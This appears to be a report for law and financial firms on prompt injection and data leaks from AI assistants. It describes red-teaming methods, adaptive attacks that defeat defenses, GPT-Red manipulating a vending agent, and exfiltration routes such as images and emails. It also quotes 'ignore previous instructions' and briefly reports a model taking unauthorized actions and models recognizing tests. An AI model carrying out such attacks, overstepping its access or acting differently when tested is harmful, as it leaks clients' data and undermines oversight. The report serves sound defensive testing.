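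An attack success rate mostly measures the third term, and sometimes the third and fourth together. The tester supplies the hostile text, so the first term is 1, and the second usually is too. Both are smaller in a firm, because most contracts contain no planted instructions and a search may not retrieve the ones that do. A firm's risk per document is therefore much lower than published success rates.

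Other differences increase the risk. A firm's assistant may have access to far more data than a test agent. An attacker may also buy the same product the firm uses and test an instruction on it before sending the firm any documents. Such an attacker needs only one attempt against the firm, so the relevant success rate is that of an attack already known to work. In Rahman and Kim's tests, the most successful version of a page succeeded far more often than the average version.

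Leak rates depend on the product as well as the model. Two legal assistants built on the same version of Claude could have very different leak rates if only one of them displays outside images. A vendor may also use a cheaper model for some steps, such as summarizing long documents, without making this obvious to customers. The advertised model's leak rate would then not apply to those steps.

Published figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, six weeks after the October results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A law firm that spends three months choosing a product may get a different model from the one it evaluated.

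Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. 鲍 reports that, in separate tests of whether GPT-6 obeys warnings, OpenAI found that its models increasingly recognized test situations and sometimes mistook the obstacles in them for prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes those results a less reliable guide to real use. If something similar happens in tests of prompt injection, a model may be less likely to resist attacks in a real data room, where nothing suggests a test, than in the laboratory.

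Finally, attack success rates, including those in this section, don't count harm that happens without an attacker. According to NeuralTrust, the most important security finding in the June card is that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions, such as moving login credentials, more often than GPT-5.5 did. An agent that moves a client's file somewhere it shouldn't while trying to be helpful has breached confidentiality, even though nobody planted an instruction.

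## Why are general checks not enough, and what does adversarial testing add?

A developer's test results are a poor guide to how one firm's assistant will behave, so the firm has to test its own assistant. Most firms already check new software before giving it client files. They send the vendor a questionnaire, ask for security certificates, hire specialists to attack the network and try the product on familiar documents. These checks catch real faults, but they don't normally test whether an instruction planted in a document can make the assistant leak confidential data. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, covers this because authorized testers try to make the system fail as an attacker would.

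### What the usual checks can find

A vendor questionnaire typically asks about encryption, staff vetting, where the vendor stores data and how soon it reports a breach. Security audits cover similar topics. For a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. An ISO 27001 certificate means an auditor has approved how a company manages information security. These checks target failures like the missing login check at Filevine. They are much weaker evidence about prompt injection, because a vendor can encrypt every file, vet every employee and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in a contract.

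A firm can add a question about attack success rates to its vendor questionnaire, but the answers are hard to compare because two vendors could give honest numbers that measure different things. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's for GPT-5 and found that Anthropic relied on campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, advises buyers to ask what the test covered and who ran it, because a vendor that commissions its own evaluation also chooses the questions. It also helps to ask whether the attackers could revise their attempts and whether the vendor tested the product with the settings the firm will use.

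In a conventional penetration test, specialists try to break into a system by looking for weak passwords, unpatched servers and web pages that run untrusted code. They usually want to find out whether an outsider can gain unauthorized access, but a planted instruction arrives by a route that the firm left open on purpose. Even so, a good tester might well have found the flaw in vLex's research assistant, or noticed that Bing would fetch any address it received.

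Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, had an assistant with this weakness. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack required no malware or access to the customer's phone. The payment was valid and the customer was entitled to see it, so a tester looking for a broken control would have had nothing to report.

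Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the case. The weakness is still plausible, because anyone who can pay a customer can write in that field. A penetration tester could also have found it if the bank had included the text its assistant reads in the scope of the test. A firm that already pays for penetration tests should therefore check whether their scope covers its assistant.

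Accuracy trials are the check that lawyers and analysts are most likely to run themselves. A firm might give the assistant 500 old contracts and compare its answers with a colleague's. This is a sensible way to check for missed clauses, but old contracts are unlikely to contain planted instructions. If such instructions were as common in contracts as in the résumés that Zhang and colleagues studied, about one in 1,400, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 500 had one. Even a hostile document might not affect the score. In the Northgate example, an accuracy trial would have marked the assistant's answer as right because the associate received a correct list of suppliers, even though the client's highest price went to the other side.

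### Static tests and attackers who adapt

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance and counts how many succeed. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it applies the same attacks to every product. Its serious weakness is that it doesn't show what happens when a real attacker fails and tries something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the target behaves.

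Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. It has stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. Its replacement is the Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks, which is harder but also fixed. Anthropic also had professional red-teamers attack its models in a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. These are the results for four models without extra safeguards:

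| Model | Fixed set, success within 15 attempts | Browser test, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 ranked last for resistance on the fixed set but first in the browser test. Mythos 5 looked more than twice as resistant as Sonnet 5 on the fixed set, but in the browser, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. The two tests involve different tasks, so some of this difference is due to the browser rather than the attackers' skill. Even so, the fixed-set results would have misled a firm choosing a browser agent about both the models' ranking and the size of the risk.

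The strongest evidence that static tests overstate security comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defenses, most of them designed to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defense with automated methods that scored each attempt and used the score to improve the next. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defenses by hand.

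Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defenses fell into four groups:

- **Extra instructions to the model.** One defense marked the text that the model should trust, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, adaptive ones more than 95%.
- **Training on known attacks.** One specially trained model gave way to 2% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.
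- **Filters that screen text for attacks.** Success rates passed 90% against three of the four filters and reached 71% against the other.
- **Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about.** One of these failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing of it, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The last pair of figures matters to firms that rely on a vendor's defenses being secret. Secrecy was worth only 19 percentage points.

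These rates are not a forecast for a law firm. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could also see the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending a contract could not. The models behind the defenses are also now old. But the limits of static testing still apply. One defense stopped 99% of the fixed attacks but fewer than 5% of the adaptive ones, and the static result gave no hint of that weakness. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks. The known court cases mostly involved attacks of that kind.

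On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also found that models used as graders can be unreliable, because an attack that misleads the target can mislead the grader too. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

### What a score of zero can establish

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test of its coding agent with an automatic safety check switched on. Later that month, a researcher's small targeted trial succeeded 60–80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

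Both figures can be correct, as Heaton points out. The commissioned test, by a company called Trajectory Labs, consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, or 720 runs per model. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

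(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 720 runs, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%. As with FrontierBreach, though, repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent. If all ten always end the same way, the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The usual correction for cases in between is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs give about as much information as 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%.

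Anthropic's browser test suggests that ρ is well above zero. Without safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48 out of 1,290. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have come from about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but they came from only 11. A firm reading the 0.00% result should therefore use the bound of 4%, not 0.4%.

Neither bound covers attacks outside the set. Both are calculated as if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, but a real attacker doesn't pick at random. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so that the attacks would be new to every model in the comparison. This was fair to the competing vendors, but it meant that nobody was trying to find the weak points of the models being tested.

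The figure from the researcher, Johann Rehberger, is also imprecise. He tried three variants five times each, so 60% means three successes out of five, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far outside the range that the commissioned test would have led a buyer to expect. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Anthropic told him that the agent was working as designed, so buyers cannot assume that the vendor will treat every such finding as a fault to fix.

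Willison (2026) reacted to the 0.00% result before Rehberger's trial appeared. He accepted that the safety check was better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation on prompt injection.

### A model trained to attack

Nasr and colleagues noted that training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks had failed to make them robust. Robustness had improved only when researchers generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. OpenAI has since done this for language models on a very large scale. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which attacker and defenders trained against each other.

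In each round of training, according to OpenAI, the software chooses a task, such as answering a question from a user's email, and a place where a stranger could plausibly have written something. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting simulated private data. It can test a limited number of drafts on the defending model before submitting one final attack. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything a real outsider could not. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack works. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task, because otherwise it could score well by refusing to do anything. Both models are then adjusted before the next round.

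In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, the repetition that Zorz warned about. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine models often failed when researchers tried them on the other eight, which suggests that this version had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent training stage for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

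OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses afterwards. The sums were small, but the case shows that an attacker can practice on a copy and then succeed against the real system.

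OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the gains on OpenAI's own tests were large. On the hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. In a new exercise with indirect injection, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and settings that OpenAI had kept out of the training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the category.

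Results from outside OpenAI are even more mixed. Anthropic ran the Gray Swan test on OpenAI's models and found that an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, almost no change. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in the comparison. OpenAI had also used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5, so the two figures reflect only the last step of the improvement. Still, they are consistent with PromptArmor's benchmark, which suggests that the training helped most against the kind of attack GPT-Red itself uses.

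The Gray Swan scenarios also show how quickly a static test can stop revealing weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in the 2025 collection, which human competitors wrote. On the successor set, Anthropic found that single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. A vendor could truthfully quote a perfect score on the first set, but a customer would learn more from the results on the second.

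OpenAI writes that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The gap for images matters to law firms and banks, which receive many scanned exhibits and photographed identity documents. OpenAI also cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would miss. That makes its 84% easier to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' finding that people beat programs. The two studies also used different targets, and Nasr and colleagues pooled the successes of everyone in the competition.

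OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so a law firm cannot run it itself. The firm still benefits if it buys a product built on a model trained with GPT-Red. But OpenAI has not tested that product with the firm's access rights, connections and documents, which leaves that testing to the firm and its vendor.

### How to test a firm's own assistant

A test of a firm's deployment should show whether an outside document can make the system, as the firm actually uses it, leak confidential data. Testers need written permission before they start, because in many countries attacking a computer system without permission is a crime even if the attacker means well. The firm's consent may not be enough, since most assistants run on vendor servers shared with other customers. The permission should name the systems and dates, give a contact for problems, and require testers to stop once they have shown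 that data can get out. Nasr and colleagues notified the providers whose models they used before running their competition.

The test should use invented client files, because a successful attack sends data out of the system, and if that data came from a genuine memo, the test itself would cause a breach. For a test based on the Northgate deal, the firm could create a fictional buyer, a board memo and a few hundred ordinary deal documents. The memo would contain a harmless marker, such as a made-up reference number that appears nowhere else and gives access to nothing. If the number turns up outside the system, it can only have come from the memo. This also solves most of the grading problem, since nobody has to use a model to judge whether the attack worked.

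The test has to cover the whole system, not just the model. The fictional deal team should have the same access rights, settings, and connections to email and file storage as a real one. Testing a vendor's demonstration account would miss the parts that differ most between firms. The same model can be more or less vulnerable depending on its setup. In Anthropic's results, attacks on Opus 5 in the browser succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

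People who approve an agent's actions can miss dangerous ones. In one study, Anthropic placed a dangerous command among the routine ones that 1,053 paid testers were approving, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects. But a firm that relies on human approval should still include it in adversarial testing, using busy staff who haven't been told which request is dangerous.

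The testers should record how far each attempt gets, and not only whether the marker escaped:

| Step | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Reading | Whether the planted document entered the model's context |
| Obeying | Whether the assistant tried to do what the document asked |
| Gathering | Whether it opened the file with the marker |
| Leaving | Whether anything reached an outside server, mailbox or shared folder |

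Without this record, a firm can pass the test for a bad reason. For example, the search may have missed the planted document when a slightly different question might have found it. The record also shows where a repair would help. If the assistant opened the memo but the browser blocked the connection to an outside server, the firm knows that the browser's block is the one barrier that worked. The firm also needs to run the same test with clean documents, as in Rahman and Kim's experiment, because some assistants send data to outside services during normal work.

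Testers should watch every route by which data could leave, including those that the vendor's documentation rules out. They should keep watching for some minutes after the assistant has answered, since one of the ReLeak routes worked only then. They should also watch the receiving end, because the firm's own network records may not show the final connection. The data could leave in an altered form, so testers should check any unexplained outgoing request as well as search for the exact marker.

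A single run proves little because models don't always respond the same way. Repeating each scenario, perhaps ten times, will catch occasional failures, but new scenarios are worth more than further repeats, for the same reason that the 0.4% and 4% figures in the Claude Code test differ. A firm that runs 30 distinct scenarios without a leak can put an upper bound of about 10% on its leak rate. It would need about 300 to lower that bound to 1%. Few firms will pay for that many, so they should use the tests to find faults rather than to measure the leak rate.

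Some testers should be free to revise their attempts based on how the assistant responds, within the limits of the written permission and a fixed budget of time. They should also know what defenses the firm uses. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers those details, since a defense that works only while it is secret is weak. The testers' report will contain working attacks on the firm's systems, so the firm should restrict it as tightly as it would a client's file. The firm should also share the findings with the vendor.

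After a repair, testers should try again with attacks that the people who made it have never seen. Anthropic did this in a two-week project with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened its automatic check, and Apollo then used a second set that it had held back. The improved check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If Apollo had reused only the first set, Anthropic could have scored well just by blocking those particular attacks.

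The firm also needs to retest after each model update, new connection and new feature. The firm doesn't choose all of these changes. Heaton observes that people who chose careful settings months ago may now be running something different because a vendor changed the default. Anthropic's automatic check became the default for new coding sessions on several plans in August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. It promised to email the administrators of large business customers first, and they would do well to schedule a retest when that email arrives. Rerunning old attacks can't establish that a system is safe, but it will quickly show whether an update has reopened a weakness the firm had already fixed.

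### The case against relying on tests

Adversarial testing is expensive. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red partly because of the time people need to design and run these exercises, and OpenAI has far more money and expertise than a law firm with twelve partners. A small firm that spends its budget on a test may have no money left to fix the problems it reveals.

The results also age quickly. Anthropic noted in its August article that OpenAI had released a new version of the competing safety check the week before, which could change the article's comparison. A firm that tests once a year will spend most of the year using a version of the product that nobody has tested for the firm.

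The most serious limit is that no number of failed attacks proves a system is safe. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A clean report might do harm if it persuades partners to connect the assistant to more files. Tests can also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attackers practice on the test scenarios and get many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the exact system and risk detection each time they try. A firm could see an alarming success rate and give up a useful product that few people would attack so persistently.

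Because of this uncertainty, Willison would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The success rate would then matter much less.

That is a good argument for limiting access first, but testing is still necessary. Firms and vendors can be wrong about what a system can reach. Microsoft's documentation was wrong about what Copilot's sandbox could reach, and researchers discovered the mistake only by trying to get data out. Outside testers regularly find problems that a vendor's own staff have missed. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, enforcement and training.

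Adversarial testing is useful even though it cannot prove that a system is safe. A hundred failed attacks leave the firm unsure, but if even one test marker reaches an outside server, the firm knows that a leak is possible and which route it took. It can then close that route before a client's real file leaks the same way.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer, but a small firm can begin with the cheapest part of adversarial testing, in which testers assume that the model has already been fooled. Acting as an ordinary user with invented files, they openly ask the assistant to send the marker to a server that the firm controls. They try each route the product offers and note which attempts get through. This takes no skill in writing attacks, and the results should stay valid longer than an attack success rate because they depend mainly on the software around the model. A route that blocks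 these requests may still be unsafe, since the product may treat a request in a document differently from one made by its user. If a route is open, the firm can report it to its vendor the same day.

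## How exposed are law firms and financial firms in practice?

A firm's exposure depends on the model it uses and what that model is connected to. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between a tool that only answers prompts, a tool connected to the firm's other applications and data, and an agent that acts on its own. It calls for lawyers to supervise more closely as access and autonomy grow. A planted instruction could also do harm in different ways in each of these deployments.

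### The same model in three deployments

A closed tool reads one file that a lawyer uploads and answers questions about it. It can't search other files or contact an outside server. If the file is an opponent's brief, the opponent could have planted text in it, but the only private information in the context is the lawyer's questions, and the tool can't send those to anyone else. The remaining danger is a misleading answer, which nobody would notice without reading the document. The tool might not tell a litigator about the weakest argument in the brief, or a merger adviser about a clause that lets the target's largest customer leave.

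Ordinary use can undo this protection. A lawyer who uploads the client's negotiating memo and the other side's draft to compare them puts private data and untrusted content into one context. The tool may also be less isolated than it appears. When Vincent AI worked on an uploaded file, its answers could run code in the lawyer's browser.

A closed tool can also contribute to a leak if someone trusts its answer. In an American lawsuit, each side normally has to hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, and firms use AI to help sort them. Sheehan and Solwa (2026), in *Prompt injection*, warn that planted text could make such a tool overlook privileged communications, so that the firm discloses legal advice to opposing counsel. The tool needs no internet connection for this, because the firm itself sends the documents.

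An assistant that searches the firm's documents and email is exposed to many more authors, because anyone who can email a lawyer can put text where retrieval might find it. The assistant can reach whatever its user is allowed to open, so if a partner has access to forty matters, a hostile email about one could lead to a leak of another client's data. The data could leave through a remotely loaded image, a link or a generated file, as in the Copilot attacks. The lawyer might see nothing odd, and the final connection to the attacker might appear only in the vendor's records.

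An agent that can also send mail and browse takes in text from any web page it visits. It can leak data without a software flaw, because sending email is part of its job. A vendor can repair an image filter, but would have to remove the email feature to close this route. LLRX warns that agents bring higher stakes and less visibility, though the visibility point is only partly right, since an email leaves a copy in the sent folder and an image request doesn't. But a lawyer who hands an agent the overnight mail is unlikely to check that folder, and Sheehan and Solwa note that an attacker could also plant instructions to delete files and audit records.

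The people with a motive differ from one kind of firm to another:

| | Litigation firm | Merger adviser | Wealth manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could plant text | Opponents, their experts, hostile witnesses | The other side, rival bidders, anyone adding files to a data room | Fund sellers, applicants, people posing as clients |
| What is in reach | Legal advice, witness notes, settlement limits | Price limits, competing bids, the existence of a deal | Holdings, identity documents, payment details |
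| What could be the first sign of a leak | An opponent who bargains unusually well | A price that stops moving, or odd trading in the shares | A fraudulent payment or a convincing scam call |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A seller who holds out for more money may have a good adviser. If a company's shares rise before a deal is public, a market regulator may investigate, but it would probably look first at the people who knew about the deal rather than at a spreadsheet or a data room. A wealth manager's client would notice a stolen payment, but would have little reason to connect it with a fund brochure that an AI assistant had summarized weeks earlier.

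Professional discipline may deter an opposing lawyer, but not a rival bidder. Someone who wants account details from a wealth manager can stay anonymous, work from another country, and send the same document to hundreds of firms.

### An estimate with assumed numbers

Multiplying the chance of a leak from one document by the number of documents gives a rough expected number of leaks in a year:

L = N × h × s × c

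N is the number of outside documents the system reads in a year, and h is the share that contain an instruction to disclose confidential data. The success rate, s, is the chance that the model obeys such an instruction and gathers the data, and c is the chance that an outbound channel is open at that point. The calculation assumes that every document reaches the model's context, which is realistic for a full document review but overstates the risk for a search.

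Suppose a firm's assistant reads 50,000 outside documents a year, one in 10,000 is hostile, 2% of attacks succeed, and a channel for sending data out is open half the time. The firm receives five hostile documents a year and should expect 5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 leaks a year, or one every twenty years. If instead one document in 100 is hostile and 10% of attacks succeed, the firm receives 500 hostile documents a year and should expect 500 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 25 leaks a year.

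Nobody measured these inputs at a firm. The success rates are within the range that testers have reported for good current models, and the figure for the open channel is a guess. The two results differ 500-fold because the success rates differ by a factor of five and the shares of hostile documents by a factor of 100.

The only large counts of planted text come from outside law and finance. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Among résumés, hidden instructions appeared in roughly one in 1,400. If a firm's documents were hostile at those rates, and a channel were open half the time, the estimate would be:

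| Assumed share of hostile documents | Hostile documents a year | Leaks a year at 2% success | Leaks a year at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (as on web pages) | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,400 (as in résumés) | 36 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 5 | 25 |

The answer increases fivefold across a row, as the attack success rate rises, and more than 1,000-fold down a column, as the share of hostile documents rises. A firm that chose a vulnerable model could face a success rate well above 10%, since attacks succeeded at least half the time against several models in one recent benchmark. Even so, the plausible range for the success rate is far narrower than the range for the share of hostile documents.

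The web and résumé rates probably overstate the threat to confidential data in one way, because almost none of the injected text was written to obtain it. Khodayari and colleagues also drew on two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted the AI system's own instructions. Most of the rest were meant to disrupt software that copies websites, protect a site's content, detect bots or promote something. Google also scanned the public web and found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website owner's experiment.

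In another way, the web figure is too low. A search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" finds blunt attacks but misses planted requests that read like part of the job, which Rahman and Kim's tests suggest are more dangerous. Web pages also aren't aimed at anyone in particular, whereas a document from the other side in a lawsuit comes from someone who wants the firm's client to lose.

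Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed the collected instructions. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarize a page. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as headings and hidden fields, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Software that converts a contract to plain text before a model reads it may therefore remove clues that help the model resist such instructions, although the study tested web pages, not contracts.

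Google saw a 32% rise in the injections it classed as malicious between November 2025 and February 2026, but three months is too short a period to project from, and Google gave no absolute count. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of résumés with hidden text kept growing in one collection even as their share fell, because applicants sent more résumés. Hidden text was more common than average among entry-level and executive candidates and least common among managers. Zhang and colleagues link this pattern to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of top ones. If motive does drive the rate, a contested merger should attract more planted text than a routine lease, but the differences between groups of candidates were small, and nobody has tested the idea on deal documents.

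A firm that looks only at the average can also misjudge how bad a year could be. In the case with 500 hostile documents, the expected number of leaks is 25 whether the documents have one author or 500. If 500 unconnected people had written them, the firm would almost certainly have some leaks every year. If one seller had put the same sentence into all 500, and the model and the outbound channel behaved the same way each time, there would be a 95% chance of no leaks and a 5% chance of 500 leaks.

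Counting adversaries may be more sensible. Suppose a firm faces 200 opposing parties a year and one in 1,000 would cheat. A cheat who has practiced on the same product might succeed 30% of the time, and again a channel is open half the time. That gives 200 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 leaks a year. If one party in 20 would cheat, the estimate is 1.5 leaks a year. Counting people removes the problem of duplicated documents, but the result still depends on the share of parties who would cheat, which nobody knows.

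A firm cannot find out how many of its opponents are willing to cheat, and it can learn little from a clean record because a successful leak may leave no trace. It has much more control over c. If no channel is open, every figure in the table falls to zero, whatever the share of hostile documents.

### Commoner ways to lose a client's data

Firms lose confidential data in more familiar ways than prompt injection. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered 12,195 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in with stolen login details in 22% of them and by phishing in 16%. About 60% involved a human element, such as someone making a mistake or being tricked. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and 85% of those had experienced phishing. Many of those phishing attempts failed, so the survey's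 figures include businesses that were targeted but not breached.

Misdirected email, which needs no attacker, is regularly among the most frequent incidents that organizations report to the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Suppose 500 people at a firm each send 5,000 outside emails a year, and one in 100,000 of those emails sends a confidential file to the wrong person. The firm would have 25 such incidents a year, as many as in the pessimistic prompt injection case. These numbers are also assumptions, but most office workers have sent an email to the wrong person, while very few have knowingly received a contract containing instructions for their software.

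Overly broad access rights are harder to count, because an employee who opens the wrong client's file seldom reports it. IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, based on 600 organizations that had suffered breaches, found that 13% had a breach involving an AI model or application. Of those, 97% lacked proper controls on access to AI. This doesn't show that the missing controls caused the breaches, since many organizations without an AI breach may have lacked them too. A causal link is plausible, however, because an assistant answering an innocent question can reveal a misfiled salary list that nobody would have found by browsing folders.

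Staff also paste client data into public chatbots. Verizon found that 15% of employees regularly used generative AI on their work devices, and that 72% of those signed in with a non-company email address. Their employers would have had little control over what those accounts kept. Carr (2026), in *How to Get Breached, Step 5*, warns accountants that pasting client data into chatbots is a fast way to lose control of their clients' most sensitive records. Bush and Gray cite an industry report that security or IT teams don't manage 91% of the AI tools in use at companies. Firms can hardly assess their exposure if they don't know which tools their staff use.

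A break-in to an AI product may not involve prompt injection. The security startup Codewall reportedly got into a global consulting firm's internal AI platform in under two hours, exposing 46.5 million chat messages and more than 728,000 files. Sheehan and Solwa present this as a prompt injection case, but they report that Codewall's software exploited weaknesses in the platform's programming interfaces and used SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

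For most firms today, prompt injection is much less common than these other causes, but a single incident can be more severe. A misdirected email usually takes one document to someone who has no use for it and may well delete it when asked. A planted instruction can make an AI assistant search for the most valuable document and send it to the person who would benefit most from it. The risks also add to each other. An attacker who has phished a colleague's password can send planted text from a trusted address, and broad access rights increase what a misled assistant can reach. A firm that tidies up its access rights therefore reduces several of these risks at once.

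### When privileged material gets out

In American courts, a party that discloses a privileged document may lose the privilege, which is called waiver. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, an inadvertent disclosure is not a waiver if the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

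The rule applies to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. It would therefore fit a case where planted text misled a document review tool and the firm gave its opponent a privileged memo. It fits much less well when an AI assistant sends the memo to an attacker's server, since nobody has made a disclosure in the proceeding. In that situation, courts would probably turn to their decisions on stolen documents.

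Those decisions mostly favor the victim. JD Supra's *When the Breach Hits the Docket* cites a 1979 case in which documents stayed privileged after a former employee stole them, and a 1993 case in which a memo stayed privileged after someone leaked it to the press. But Mondaq's *Ransomware With Data Exfiltration And Threatened Leak Extortion* cites a 2013 decision that privilege survives only if the holder had taken reasonable precautions against theft. It also cites a 2018 Arkansas decision that stolen documents lost their privilege when the press published them, though information that had stayed secret did not.

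The dispute is therefore likely to depend on whether the firm's precautions were reasonable, and the firm should be ready to prove it. EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) cites a ruling in which a party lost its privilege because it hadn't shown that its checks before handing over documents were reasonable. The amendments encourage litigants to use Rule 502 more widely. The rule also lets a federal court order in advance that disclosures connected with the case will not count as waiver, though EDRM cautions that its protections are not "bullet proof".

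Winning the argument over privilege may not help much. Privilege can stop an opponent from using a memo as evidence, but the opponent still knows the client's settlement limit. In a merger, there may be no lawsuit, but the buyer has still lost its bargaining position.

A client whose information leaks may sue the firm. The law firm Clark Hill represented Guo Wengui in an asylum case, and a hacker published Guo's confidential information online. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes how Guo sued for malpractice, arguing that Clark Hill had not taken enough precautions, and demanded Clark Hill's reports on the attack. Clark Hill claimed that an outside security company's report was privileged, but the court ordered the firm to hand it over. A firm that investigates a leak may therefore have to give the client its findings.

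### Heppner concerned a client who used a chatbot

Lawyers discussing AI and privilege often cite *United States v. Heppner*, a case that involved no attack. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense after receiving a grand jury subpoena. He did this on his own initiative and later shared the reports with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that the documents fell outside both attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared by or for lawyers ahead of litigation.

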